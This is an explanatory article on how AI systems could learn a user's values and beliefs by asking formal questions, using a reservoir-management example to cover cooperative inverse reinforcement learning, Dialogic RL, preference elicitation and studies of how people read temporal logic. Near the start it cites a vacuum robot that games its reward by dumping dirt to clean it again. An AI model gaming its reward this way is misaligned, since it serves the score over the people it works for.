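# Formal question-asking interfaces: how an AI could elicit a person's values and knowledge

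## Why an AI would ask a person questions, and what it needs to learn

A formal question-asking interface lets an AI system ask its user, the person it acts for, questions that have an exact meaning in a formal language. The AI uses the answers to work out what the user values and believes. It might ask how probable an event is, or how good the result of an action would be on average. The idea is part of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Its most developed version is Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

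People are bad at writing down goals for a machine, which is the obvious alternative to having it ask questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. If nobody can write the goal down reliably, the machine has to learn it from the person. A small decision problem shows what exactly it has to learn.

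### A reservoir before a storm

A reservoir manager uses an AI to operate the gates. A severe storm may be coming, and the AI must either HOLD the water or RELEASE some of it. Holding leaves the manager with a full reservoir if no severe storm comes, and leads to a flood if one does. The full reservoir is worth 1 to the manager and the flood is worth 0. Releasing has the same result with or without the storm, and that result is worth r, a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are called utilities, and they measure how much a person wants each outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to maximise a numerical score, the score at each step is called the reward.

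The manager believes the storm has probability p. The expected value of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For HOLD, this is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, or 1 − p. For RELEASE, it is r. So HOLD is better when 1 − p exceeds r.

A policy, such as "hold unless a warning arrives", gives an action for everything the AI might observe. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. If the AI holds through a severe storm, it earns 0 when releasing would have earned r, so its regret is r. If it releases and no storm arrives, its regret is 1 − r. The AI doesn't know p or r at first, so it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible pairs (p, r), and revises these as evidence comes in.

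All this assumes that the manager has a utility function, but behavioural economists have collected plenty of evidence that people choose irrationally. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), finds this objection unconvincing. She gives some weight to the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, which derive expected-utility maximisation from a few natural assumptions about choice. She gives more weight to the amount of working theory in control, games and reinforcement learning that rests on expected utility. These reasons support a modelling choice, and one could accept them and still doubt that any real manager has an r accurate to two decimal places. The next difficulty, however, arises even for a perfectly consistent manager.

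### Watching, comparing, asking

An AI could try to learn what a person wants by watching them act. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour, assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Any behaviour at all is optimal for a person whose utility function rewards exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued along these lines that it is impossible to determine a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy, who recounts the argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, holds that it can be done.

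People are often still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person, for instance somebody who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The learner is assumed to be "no-regret", meaning that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, where the same choice recurs, an observer who bets on whatever the learner did last will do nearly as well as the learner, with a total shortfall of at most 1 plus a bound on the learner's own regret. Inferring the rewards themselves is harder, because someone who has settled on thrillers has stopped giving evidence about how much they dislike musicals. For every method of guessing the rewards, there is some no-regret learner on whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

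Noise in the person's choices can help here. If they pick better options more often, following the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, then the frequencies of their choices give information about the sizes of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case, assuming that the learner's estimates converge to the truth and that the observer knows the sum of the rewards.

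Another way is to collect comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describes the usual loop. The system produces stretches of behaviour with its current policy, shows them to a person in pairs, and records which one in each pair the person prefers. It then fits a reward function to those preferences and trains the policy on that function.

Learning from human comparisons runs as three parallel processes, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so that the comparisons keep up with a policy that is still changing. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) points out that people only have to judge behaviour, not produce it, so this demands less of them than demonstration does.

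In the reservoir example, plain comparisons of outcomes reveal little. Every manager with r between 0 and 1 ranks a full reservoir first, release second and flood last, so the ranking doesn't narrow r within that range. It also gives no information about p, because each outcome already specifies whether the storm came.

The remaining option is to ask the manager. To learn p, the AI can ask, "How likely is a severe storm?" To learn r, it can describe a gamble between a full reservoir and a flood, and ask what chance of the full reservoir would make the manager indifferent between gambling and releasing water. That chance is r, by the definition of expected value. These two answers settle what a long record of decisions might leave open, if the manager understands the questions and can answer them, which is a big assumption. Kosoy favours dialogue for a more philosophical reason. She finds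 it plausible that only agents who use language have values definite enough to extend to situations they have never met.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known formal setting for a machine that is uncertain about a person's goals is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. A parameter θ determines the reward function. At the start, θ and the first state are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

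The robot's payoff is the human's reward. If the human wants coffee, the robot aims to get coffee for the human, not for itself. The human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although nobody has programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a decision problem for a single agent with partial information. Each hidden state in that problem combines a world state with a value of θ. At least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot does not need to remember how it formed that belief. The reduction requires θ to be the human's only private information.

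A toy example in the same paper shows why a person should not simply demonstrate the action that is best on its own. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second. Over both rounds, making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixed choice is worth 51, so the mixed choice is better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5.

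The paper tests this in simulation, on a grid where a simulated human first steers the robot and the robot then acts alone. Over 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach led to lower regret than demonstrations chosen to score well. No people took part, so the result is evidence of what good teaching would achieve, but little evidence that people teach that way. The theory also assumes that the human and robot can coordinate their policies in advance, which the paper's authors call infeasible in reality.

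CIRL has become the starting point for a family of models called assistance games, the name Filan (2021) uses in an interview with Hadfield-Menell. The standard definition doesn't fully cover the reservoir example, because the human's private information is only about rewards. The probabilities that govern the world are part of the game's description, which both players know, so the manager can have private knowledge of r but not of p.

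### Two managers who agree for different reasons

Suppose a calm manager gives the storm a probability of 0.1 and values releasing at 0.8, while a worried manager gives the storm 0.4 and values releasing at 0.5. Both choose HOLD. Then a warning arrives that is twice as likely before a severe storm as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, it doubles the odds of the storm, from 1:9 to 2:9 for the calm manager and from 4:6 to 8:6 for the worried one.

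| | Calm manager | Worried manager |
|---|---|---|
| Storm probability p, before the warning | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of RELEASE, r | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of HOLD, before the warning | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Storm probability, after the warning | 0.182 | 0.571 |
| Value of HOLD, after the warning | 0.818 | 0.429 |
| Better action after the warning | HOLD | RELEASE |

An AI that had watched both managers before the warning could not have told them apart. From HOLD, it could infer only that p + r is less than 1, and the sum is 0.9 for both managers. Noisy choices would not help either, at least under the Boltzmann model with equal noise, because the frequency of HOLD depends on the gap between the two expected values, which is 0.1 for both managers.

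If the AI mistakes the worried manager for the calm one and goes on holding, it gets 0.429 instead of 0.5, by the manager's own beliefs and values. The opposite mistake loses less, giving 0.8 instead of 0.818. The problem isn't limited to these two hand-picked managers. If the AI's prior treats every pair (p, r) as equally likely, about 77 percent of the managers who hold before the warning should still hold after it, so an AI that carries on holding goes against the manager's own judgement in nearly one case in four.

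More observation could distinguish the two managers, for example by showing what each does after a warning, but that is little use to an AI that must operate the gates the first time a warning comes. The AI would do better to ask each manager to choose between releasing water and taking a gamble with a 65 percent chance of a full reservoir and a 35 percent chance of a flood. The calm manager would release and the worried one would gamble. Because the question fixes the odds, the choice depends only on r, not on the manager's belief about the real storm.

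If the AI has a good weather model, it may well be right to ask the manager only for r and use its own probability of a storm. But it still needs the manager's p to interpret what the manager has done. An AI that assumes everybody puts the storm at 0.1 will conclude from the worried manager's HOLD that r is below 0.9, when the manager's real belief implies that r is below 0.6. The manager may also know more than the AI about the many things that matter but have no forecasting model, such as whether the farms downstream would cope with a sudden release. The AI can also learn how much the manager trusts a forecast. Kosoy would let the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user could never carry out, so that the AI can run them and act on the results.

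### Dialogic Reinforcement Learning

Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning (Dialogic RL) is designed to learn a user's beliefs and values. She described it around 2019 in comments on the online forum LessWrong and called the description preliminary. The AI asks questions in a formal language about a model of the world. It attaches an annotation to each question, a plain-language text that explains the question and argues that the explanation is accurate. To keep the questions harmless, the AI picks partly at random among the good ones instead of always taking the highest-scoring one (quantilization), and it also produces arguments against its own annotations. In the outside world, it starts with a baseline policy assumed to be fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it as it learns. The scheme also allows for users who refuse to answer, change their minds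 or contradict themselves. Under a commitment mechanism, the AI asks for a firm answer shortly before an irreversible step. The user can also question the AI, and a later variant adds a way to shut it down in case the scheme's assumptions are wrong. The goal is low subjective regret, meaning that the AI should eventually do about as well as the best policy, judged by the user's own beliefs and values. Kosoy says most of the scheme's many parts reflect particular assumptions about the user. In her 2023 overview, she proposes a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, for learning a user's values and acting on them.

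## The formal language and the questions it can express

Kosoy calls the formal language F. It describes a model of the world, which she calls M. Sentences of F are true or false, and numerical expressions of F have a value. She asks only that F be highly expressive and doesn't give it a grammar, so the formal questions below use an invented notation.

M describes the world from the AI's point of view. In the reservoir example, the observations include gauge readings, forecasts and whatever the manager types. The actions include opening a gate and putting a question on the manager's screen. M also includes rewards, which represent what the manager values, and corruption, which is anything that manipulates the manager or makes their answers unreliable, such as a forged forecast.

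M also includes the question interface and the manager's behaviour. The AI needs to model these because asking a question is one of its actions, and it has to predict what asking will do. F can therefore express questions about questions, such as how likely the manager is to give a different answer tomorrow.

This self-reference can produce questions that have no right answer. Suppose the AI asks for the probability of the sentence "Your answer to this question will be less than 0.5." A manager who plans to say 0.9 knows that this would make the sentence false, so they should say 0. But saying 0 would make it true, so they should say 1. Every other number fails in the same way.

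*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in the design of Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. Publishing a prediction can change the event it is about, as when a forecast of a water shortage makes people hoard water. The paper treats publishing as an intervention. It counts a number q as consistent if the system would still predict q, supposing that it published q. There may be several consistent numbers, or none. The same method would give the manager's puzzle an exact meaning ("How likely would the sentence be if you answered q?"), but it wouldn't guarantee that a consistent answer exists.

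### Probabilities and expected values

The two basic questions in F ask for the probability of a sentence and the expected value of a numerical expression. Here are some for the reservoir, with time in hours:

- `P(storm)`
  How likely is a severe storm in the next two days?
- `P(storm | warning)`
  How likely is it if a warning arrives?
- `E[level(48) | RELEASE]`
  If the AI releases water, what will the water level be in 48 hours, on average?
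- `P(∀t ≤ 87600: flood(t) → ∃s (t − 6 ≤ s < t ∧ warning(s)))`
  How likely is it that, for the next ten years, every flood will have a warning in the six hours before it?
- `E[Σ(t = 1…8760) 0.9999^t · R(t) | policy = π ∧ ∀t ≤ 8760: (¬C(t) ∧ (inflow(t) > 900 → ∃s (t − 6 ≤ s < t ∧ warning(s))))] − E[Σ(t = 1…8760) 0.9999^t · R(t) | policy = β ∧ ∀t ≤ 8760: (¬C(t) ∧ (inflow(t) > 900 → ∃s (t − 6 ≤ s < t ∧ warning(s))))]`
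  Over the next year, how much better would policy π do than the baseline policy β, if nobody manipulates the manager and a warning precedes every dangerous inflow?

Even the last one is an abbreviation, because π stands for a complete policy, which might be a program thousands of lines long, and R(t) stands for everything the manager cares about in hour t.

The probability of a sentence is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Finding an expected value from probabilities takes more questions. If the gauge records whole metres, the AI can find the expected level by asking how likely it is to be at least 1 metre, at least 2 metres and so on, and adding up the answers.

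The right probability is less obvious for a sentence about infinitely many cases, such as "the reservoir never overflows". *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) defines probabilities for sentences of higher-order logic, a language in which functions can take other functions as arguments. It uses Haim Gaifman's condition, under which the probability that a claim holds in every case is the limit of the probabilities that it holds in longer and longer finite lists of cases. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that this condition follows if the language has a name for every object its sentences are about.

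A user could easily miss some consequences of the condition. Suppose the manager thinks the reservoir has a 1 percent chance of overflowing each year, independently of other years. The probability of no overflow in a century is then 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, and it shrinks towards 0 as the number of years grows. So a manager who gives "the reservoir never overflows" a probability of even 0.01 has contradicted their own yearly estimate.

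### Turning values into questions

If the AI asks how good RELEASE is and the manager says "0.8", the answer means nothing without a scale, because multiplying all the manager's utilities by 100, or adding 7 to each, would leave every choice the same. So the AI first has to fix two points on the scale. In the reservoir example, these are 0 for a flood and 1 for a full reservoir.

The gamble that would reveal r, between a full reservoir and a flood, is a standard gamble. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses this method for outcomes of any kind, with the best and worst possible outcomes as the two fixed points.

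The AI can pose the gamble by asking the manager to suppose a 20 percent chance of a severe storm. HOLD then has an expected value of 0.8, and if the manager finds RELEASE exactly as good, r is 0.8 too. The calm manager would be indifferent at 20 percent, and the worried manager at 50 percent. Since people make systematic errors with gambles, a real person's answer is only evidence about r.

In F, the standard gamble is an equation between the expected reward under the gamble and the expected reward under RELEASE. Asking about values therefore requires no special type of question, but it does require a model of what the reward depends on, and Kosoy leaves several options open. The reward could be something the AI perceives directly, or something it can only investigate. The user's preferences could change over time in conflicting ways. There could also be Knightian uncertainty, where nobody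 can settle on a single probability distribution.

### Rewards the AI cannot observe

The manager may care about things that no gauge measures, such as whether a release kills the fish downstream. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers such cases. Her first example shows that an AI cannot learn every hidden reward. In it, the AI has two hypotheses about the reward. The best action depends on which is true, but nothing the AI could observe would favour one over the other.

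Replacing the true reward with its average over the AI's uncertainty leaves expected utility unchanged but hides this failure. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and each assigns a reward of 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. The average reward is then 0.5 for both actions, so the AI appears to have no regret whatever it does. Measured by the true reward, it gets 0.5 less per step on average than an agent that knows which hypothesis is true.

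Kosoy's solution is to define a state of the world by what the AI would observe after each possible course of action. Two states that lead to the same predictions count as one. An instrumental reward function gives each state a value. The value must vary continuously, and a state that behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others must have the average of their values. No experiment could distinguish such a state from the coin toss, so any other value would depend on something unobservable.

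Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward (one that is right on average). Running the experiment can reduce the reward the AI earns. In her example, an AI makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter would let it see the result, but would also jolt the machinery and ruin the paperclips. To do well, the AI has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and earn rewards it can't see. Asking a person about the reward is also an experiment, and an AI can't do it all the time. Kosoy gives this as one of her reasons for studying the problem.

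Instrumental rewards are poorly suited to valuing what happens after the AI is destroyed. If the AI receives the same blank observation for ever, all the worlds in which it no longer exists count as a single state with a single value. For example, a gate controller that could save a town only by flooding its own control room would have no reason to prefer a future in which the town survives to one in which both are lost. Kosoy suggests that an agent that can defer to a human advisor might handle such cases, but she leaves the proof for later work.

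### How an answer rules out hypotheses

A hypothesis about the reservoir manager is a pair (p, r), or a point in the unit square. Each formal question has a definite answer at every point. When the manager answers, the AI discards the points where the answer would have been different. Exact answers to two questions, such as p = 0.4 and r = 0.5, leave only one point. Yes-or-no answers remove pieces of the square that vary in size.

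The table shows the worried manager example for an AI whose prior gives all pairs equal probability. Each row adds a piece of evidence to the rows above it.

| Evidence | Hypotheses that remain | Share of all pairs | Share of the remaining pairs that favour HOLD after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | 39% |
| The manager chooses HOLD before the warning | p + r < 1 | 50% | 77% |
| The manager would rather gamble on a 35 percent storm chance than release | r < 0.65 | 44% | 80% |
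| The manager thinks a storm is more likely than one in three | p > 1/3 | 22% | 65% |

After three pieces of evidence, the AI has ruled out almost four-fifths of the hypotheses, and its best guess is still HOLD. The guess is wrong, because the worried manager would want it to release water after a warning. A more complicated question would have settled the matter at once:

`E[R | warning, HOLD] > E[R | warning, RELEASE]?`

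An answer of "no" is enough for the AI to choose an action, even though it doesn't narrow p or r to a single value. But to answer correctly, the manager must update the storm probability by Bayes' rule, calculate the expected value of holding and compare it with the value of releasing. The AI asks fewer questions because the manager does this calculation. For a user who can't do it, three easier questions may be more useful.

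### What simpler query languages can do

Many systems for learning preferences use a much smaller language than F. The systems Braziunas and Boutilier study can ask about preferences between outcomes, but not about the user's beliefs. Each outcome is a list of attributes. For a reservoir, these might be water stored, electricity generated and crops lost. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so asking about each one is impractical.

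The simplest way around this is to assume that utility is a sum of terms, one for each attribute. A local query then concerns a single attribute while the others stay fixed. For example, the AI could use a standard gamble between the best and worst levels of crop loss to find out how bad the levels in between are. To learn how much crops matter compared with electricity, it would also need global queries, which concern complete outcomes.

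A simple sum fails if attributes interact. For instance, losing crops might matter more when the region has little food in storage. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore divide the attributes into groups that can overlap, and add up the utilities of the groups. Each local query covers one group, while the attributes that interact with that group are held at reference levels. To put the groups on a common scale, the system needs the utilities of only two complete outcomes for each group.

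They tested this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Dividing the attributes into 13 groups reduced the problem to 378 numbers. The system recommended the car with the smallest worst-case loss across all the utility functions that fitted the answers so far. Most strategies, including ones that asked only local questions, reduced this loss from 0.30 to 0.05 with fewer than 40 questions. Only strategies that included global questions could bring it to zero. The users were simulated, with randomly generated preferences, so the experiments measure how informative the questions are, not how well people answer them.

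Two features of this setting don't carry over to an AI that acts for someone in the world. First, Braziunas and Boutilier take the division into groups as given. If the user's preferences cut across those groups, the model will misrepresent them, and the queries aren't designed to detect this. Second, a person renting a car doesn't need to tell the system how likely a storm is. F could express questions about the division into groups, storms and the long-term results of a policy.

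The drawback is that people struggle with long questions. Braziunas and Boutilier cite older research according to which people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. The question about a year of reservoir management far exceeds that limit, which is why Kosoy wants every formal question to have an annotation. The AI can also run into difficulty. If F can describe arbitrary computer programs, no algorithm can determine the truth of all its sentences, so the AI won't always be able to work out which hypotheses an answer rules out.

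### What "if the AI does this" means

Some of the most useful questions are about what would happen if the AI took a certain action. These questions are ambiguous when other people respond to the AI's policy.

Suppose that farmers below the dam can read the AI's program, and decide in spring whether to plant the fields by the river. If they see that the AI would release water after a storm warning, they leave the fields bare. If they see that it would hold, they plant. A warning then arrives, and these are the values of the possible results for the manager:

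| | Fields bare | Fields planted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI releases | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The AI holds | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the fields bare, the expected value of holding seems to be 0.9. But the fields are bare only because the AI is going to release, and an AI that holds will face planted fields and get 0.6. Holding looks better than releasing whatever the farmers have done, yet the policy of holding is worth 0.6 and the policy of releasing is worth 0.7. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor that fills a box with money according to what it expects a person to choose.

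An AI that learns the value of each action by experience would get this wrong. If it started by releasing, it would notice that holding is better when the fields are bare, and would switch. The farmers would then plant, and the AI would be stuck at 0.6. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a general result by Bell and colleagues from 2021 that such agents cannot settle on a policy if adopting it makes another action look better. A policy like this is called non-ratifiable, and the best policy in the example, releasing, is one.

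Kosoy answers by asking what the choice means to the user. In some sense, the manager chooses the AI's policy by deciding which program to run. So from the manager's point of view, the policy is the action, and everything the AI sees and does is part of the outcome. The question should then be "What would happen if you gave the AI this policy?", which the manager can answer unambiguously with 0.7 for releasing and 0.6 for holding.

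The AI still has to turn these answers into a model it can plan with. Kosoy does this by imagining an adversary, Murphy, who guesses the AI's policy in advance. The world then behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy. If the AI acts differently from the guess, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with the highest possible reward forever. The AI chooses the policy whose worst-case outcome is best.

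In the example, suppose the AI holds. If Murphy guessed that it would hold, it gets 0.6. If he guessed that it would release, it goes to Nirvana. Murphy wants the AI to do badly, so he guesses correctly, and the worst case for holding is 0.6. By the same reasoning, the worst case for releasing is 0.7, so the AI releases, as the manager's beliefs recommend. Nirvana never needs to exist, because its only purpose is to make wrong guesses unattractive to Murphy.

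Murphy can still avoid a penalty for a wrong guess if the error is never revealed. The farmers might plant according to a guess about what the AI would do in an extreme storm that never comes. The AI would then have no occasion to depart from the guess, and Murphy could make a good policy look bad. For an AI that chooses at random, Kosoy says the method needs statistical tests and several models instead of one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* implements worst-case planning for simple Newcomb-type problems with a finite number of outcomes and no user to question.

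The answer also depends on when the manager thinks the choice takes place. A manager who imagines installing the program in winter will count the farmers' response as a result of the policy, while one who imagines installing it in summer will treat the fields as already planted or bare. The AI adopts whichever view the manager holds. Kosoy would either explain the intended meaning to the user or define the formal question in terms of the user's own view of the choice. Either way, the questions are harder because the manager has to judge whole policies instead of single actions.

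### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Two current projects are developing languages that could do part of what F is supposed to do. One is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA asked its theory teams to define the grammar and exact meaning of languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write models of the world. Engineers already have many specialised languages, from differential equations to diagrams of computer processes. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a common framework for expressing and combining them. The framework should handle random and continuous processes, as well as ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty.

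A user of this framework would also write specifications, which define acceptable behaviour. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. In the reservoir example, if doing nothing means keeping the gates shut, then HOLD adds no flood risk and RELEASE reduces it. Both actions therefore satisfy the limit, and the AI still needs to know r to choose between them. The comparison with doing nothing is also ambiguous in the same way as the farmers' example, since people may respond to a policy of inaction.

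Ammann expects that as AI systems take over proving that designs meet their specifications, people will mainly need to check the specifications themselves for errors. The programme therefore includes tools to help people express their goals and assumptions, even when their knowledge is partial or hard to put into words. This is close to Kosoy's aim, but people and AI systems would write the specifications together, and the AI would not have to infer a full utility function. ARIA has since narrowed the programme's applications to cybersecurity, so its first big tests will probably be of software, not of how well the languages capture what somebody wants.

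For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead start from statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and give each one a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are valid statements, but "Red is the best color" is not. The system can therefore represent values as facts about people. A query consists of two statements, or combinations of statements built with "not" and "and", and the system estimates the probability of one given the other.

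Anyone can read the reservoir query "How likely is a severe storm at the dam this week, given that the forecaster has issued a warning?", but the system might not understand it in the same way. In F, the grammar and the model fix the meaning of a sentence, whereas Scientist AI learns meaning in training, by learning to use a statement consistently with its paraphrases, its translations and the evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that this will work well enough. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio was asked which part of the research might be hard, and he named the risk that the meanings of the system's variables drift away from their wording.

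Scientist AI also lacks some of the structure that F could have. Its queries return probabilities, so it would have to combine the answers to many queries to get an expected water level. Its developers say that it doesn't handle logical constraints directly. For example, it would have to learn that "the reservoir never overflows" can't be more probable than "the reservoir does not overflow this year", because no built-in rule enforces this.

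The design by Bengio and colleagues separates statements that something is true from records that somebody said it, a distinction that would be useful in F. Most text enters their system only as a record of who said what, where and when, and the system then estimates whether the claim is true. An AI could treat its user's answers the same way. It would record "the manager said that the chance of a storm is 40 percent" as an observation and treat "the manager believes that the chance is 40 percent" as a hypothesis, which the answer supports to the extent that the manager understood the question and nobody interfered.

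## What people can and cannot answer

An answer from the reservoir manager is good evidence only if the manager understood the question and had something definite to report. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people report probabilities and values. Research on whether people understand formal questions is newer, and much of it comes from computer scientists who want people to check the rules they give to machines.

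### Reading a formal language

F has no grammar yet, so nobody can test how well people read it. The closest evidence concerns temporal logic, a family of languages for describing what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. It can express, for example, that the gates always open in the hour after a warning.

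Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the last three, participants translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. These are the shares of answers that were wrong:

| | 57 logic students | 29 researchers | 11 logic students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
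| Writing: English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many of the mistakes would matter at the reservoir. In LTL, "the gates stay shut until a warning arrives" is false if no warning ever arrives. About half of the 57 students missed this, and so did most of the 11. Another common mistake was to read a formula with no "always" in front as a standing rule. Without that word, "if there is a warning, the gates open an hour later" applies only to the first moment. A manager who misread it would report the probability that the rule holds for ten years when the AI had asked about a single hour.

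In Dialogic RL the AI writes the questions and the manager only reads them, so the lower error rates are the relevant ones. But everyone in these surveys had seen LTL before, and the formulas were tiny, most of them describing a panel with three coloured lights.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested people more like ordinary users. Of their 62 participants, 49 had little or no background in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities, and judged whether following each rule would guarantee victory in a simple game of capture the flag. They could answer that it would, that some plan could follow the rule and still lose, or that no plan could follow the rule.

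Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules guaranteed victory, so a person who always said that a rule did so would have scored about 50 percent. Participants gave that answer more often than the opposite one, even for rules that allowed a defeat. For someone checking that an AI will be safe, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

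The experiment also compared rules presented as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. People tended to prefer the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three. This suggests that an annotation has to do more than put the symbols into words. However, the English in this study was a mechanical rewording, so the experiment didn't test whether an explanation would help.

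Training helps only a little. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 who knew the subject were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Vinter on people trained in Z, another specification language. These people fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned things from the real world, as every question to the reservoir manager does.

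*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment that encouraged people to work through the rules more actively. One group did no such exercise, a second did, and a third did and also received feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

Bisping, Loch and colleagues are more hopeful in *Tempus fugit* (2026). They think the core ideas of temporal logic are easy to grasp but the notation frightens people off. In their browser game, the player is a wizard whose spells work only when a temporal-logic formula is true, and the game deliberately gives no translation of the formulas on the cards. The paper describes the game's design and doesn't measure what players learn.

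### Judging examples instead of rules

People do better when they can judge one case at a time. Greenman and colleagues also showed participants a formula and a sequence of lights, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. The 57 students showed a misconception in 64 of their 513 answers, or about one in eight. The comparison with the translation questions is loose because the formulas differed. Still, checking one sequence is easier than checking every plan a rule allows, as the capture-the-flag players had to do.

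A user may not need to see a formula. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table according to a rule that the robot represented in LTL, and the robot never set the table incorrectly in the tests afterwards. Its final beliefs about the rule had a median similarity of 0.83 to the intended formula, where 1 is a perfect match. So the robot could behave correctly in every test while still being somewhat uncertain about the rule, and this uncertainty could lead to mistakes in situations where the remaining candidate rules disagree.

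*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends this approach. The user labels example sequences as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label removes every formula inconsistent with it, so the learner can start from millions of candidates. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

People can also have trouble labeling examples. In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried to use Baum's algorithm, which trains a neural network by constructing inputs and asking for their labels, on handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

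The blurs were a predictable result of how a learner chooses its questions. It gains little from a label it can already predict, so it benefits more from asking about cases near the boundary between two categories, where people are also unsure. A standard gamble can have the same problem. Suppose the AI looks for r by offering the manager a 50 percent chance of a full reservoir, then 75 percent, then 62.5, halving the remaining range each time. Every question brings the manager closer to indifference, so the last few questions, which are meant to make the estimate precise, will get the least reliable answers.

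One response is to let people say "I don't know" and to let the learner classify those cases however it likes. Angluin and colleagues argue that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter what the learner calls it. This works for blurs. It also works for a manager who is truly indifferent between two actions. It doesn't work for a manager who has a stake in the choice but hasn't figured out which option is better. (How an interface should handle refusals is a separate problem.)

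A formal system can also ask questions that are easy to answer but strange. *Querying Users and Other Knowledge Sources*, a section of a standard AI textbook, describes a program that diagnoses household wiring. The program asks whether a switch is up, and after the user says yes, it later asks whether the same switch is down, because it has no information that the two positions are related. The textbook also warns that users typically don't know what is relevant or which vocabulary to use, so the system can't just wait for them to volunteer what they know.

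### Putting a number on a belief

Even if the manager understands what a severe storm is, the AI still needs a probability, and people's probabilities are often far off. A person is calibrated if, among the events they call 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. In experiments from the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained some unknown quantity. If the students had been calibrated, about 2 percent of the true values would have fallen outside the ranges, but in the first groups roughly 40 percent did.

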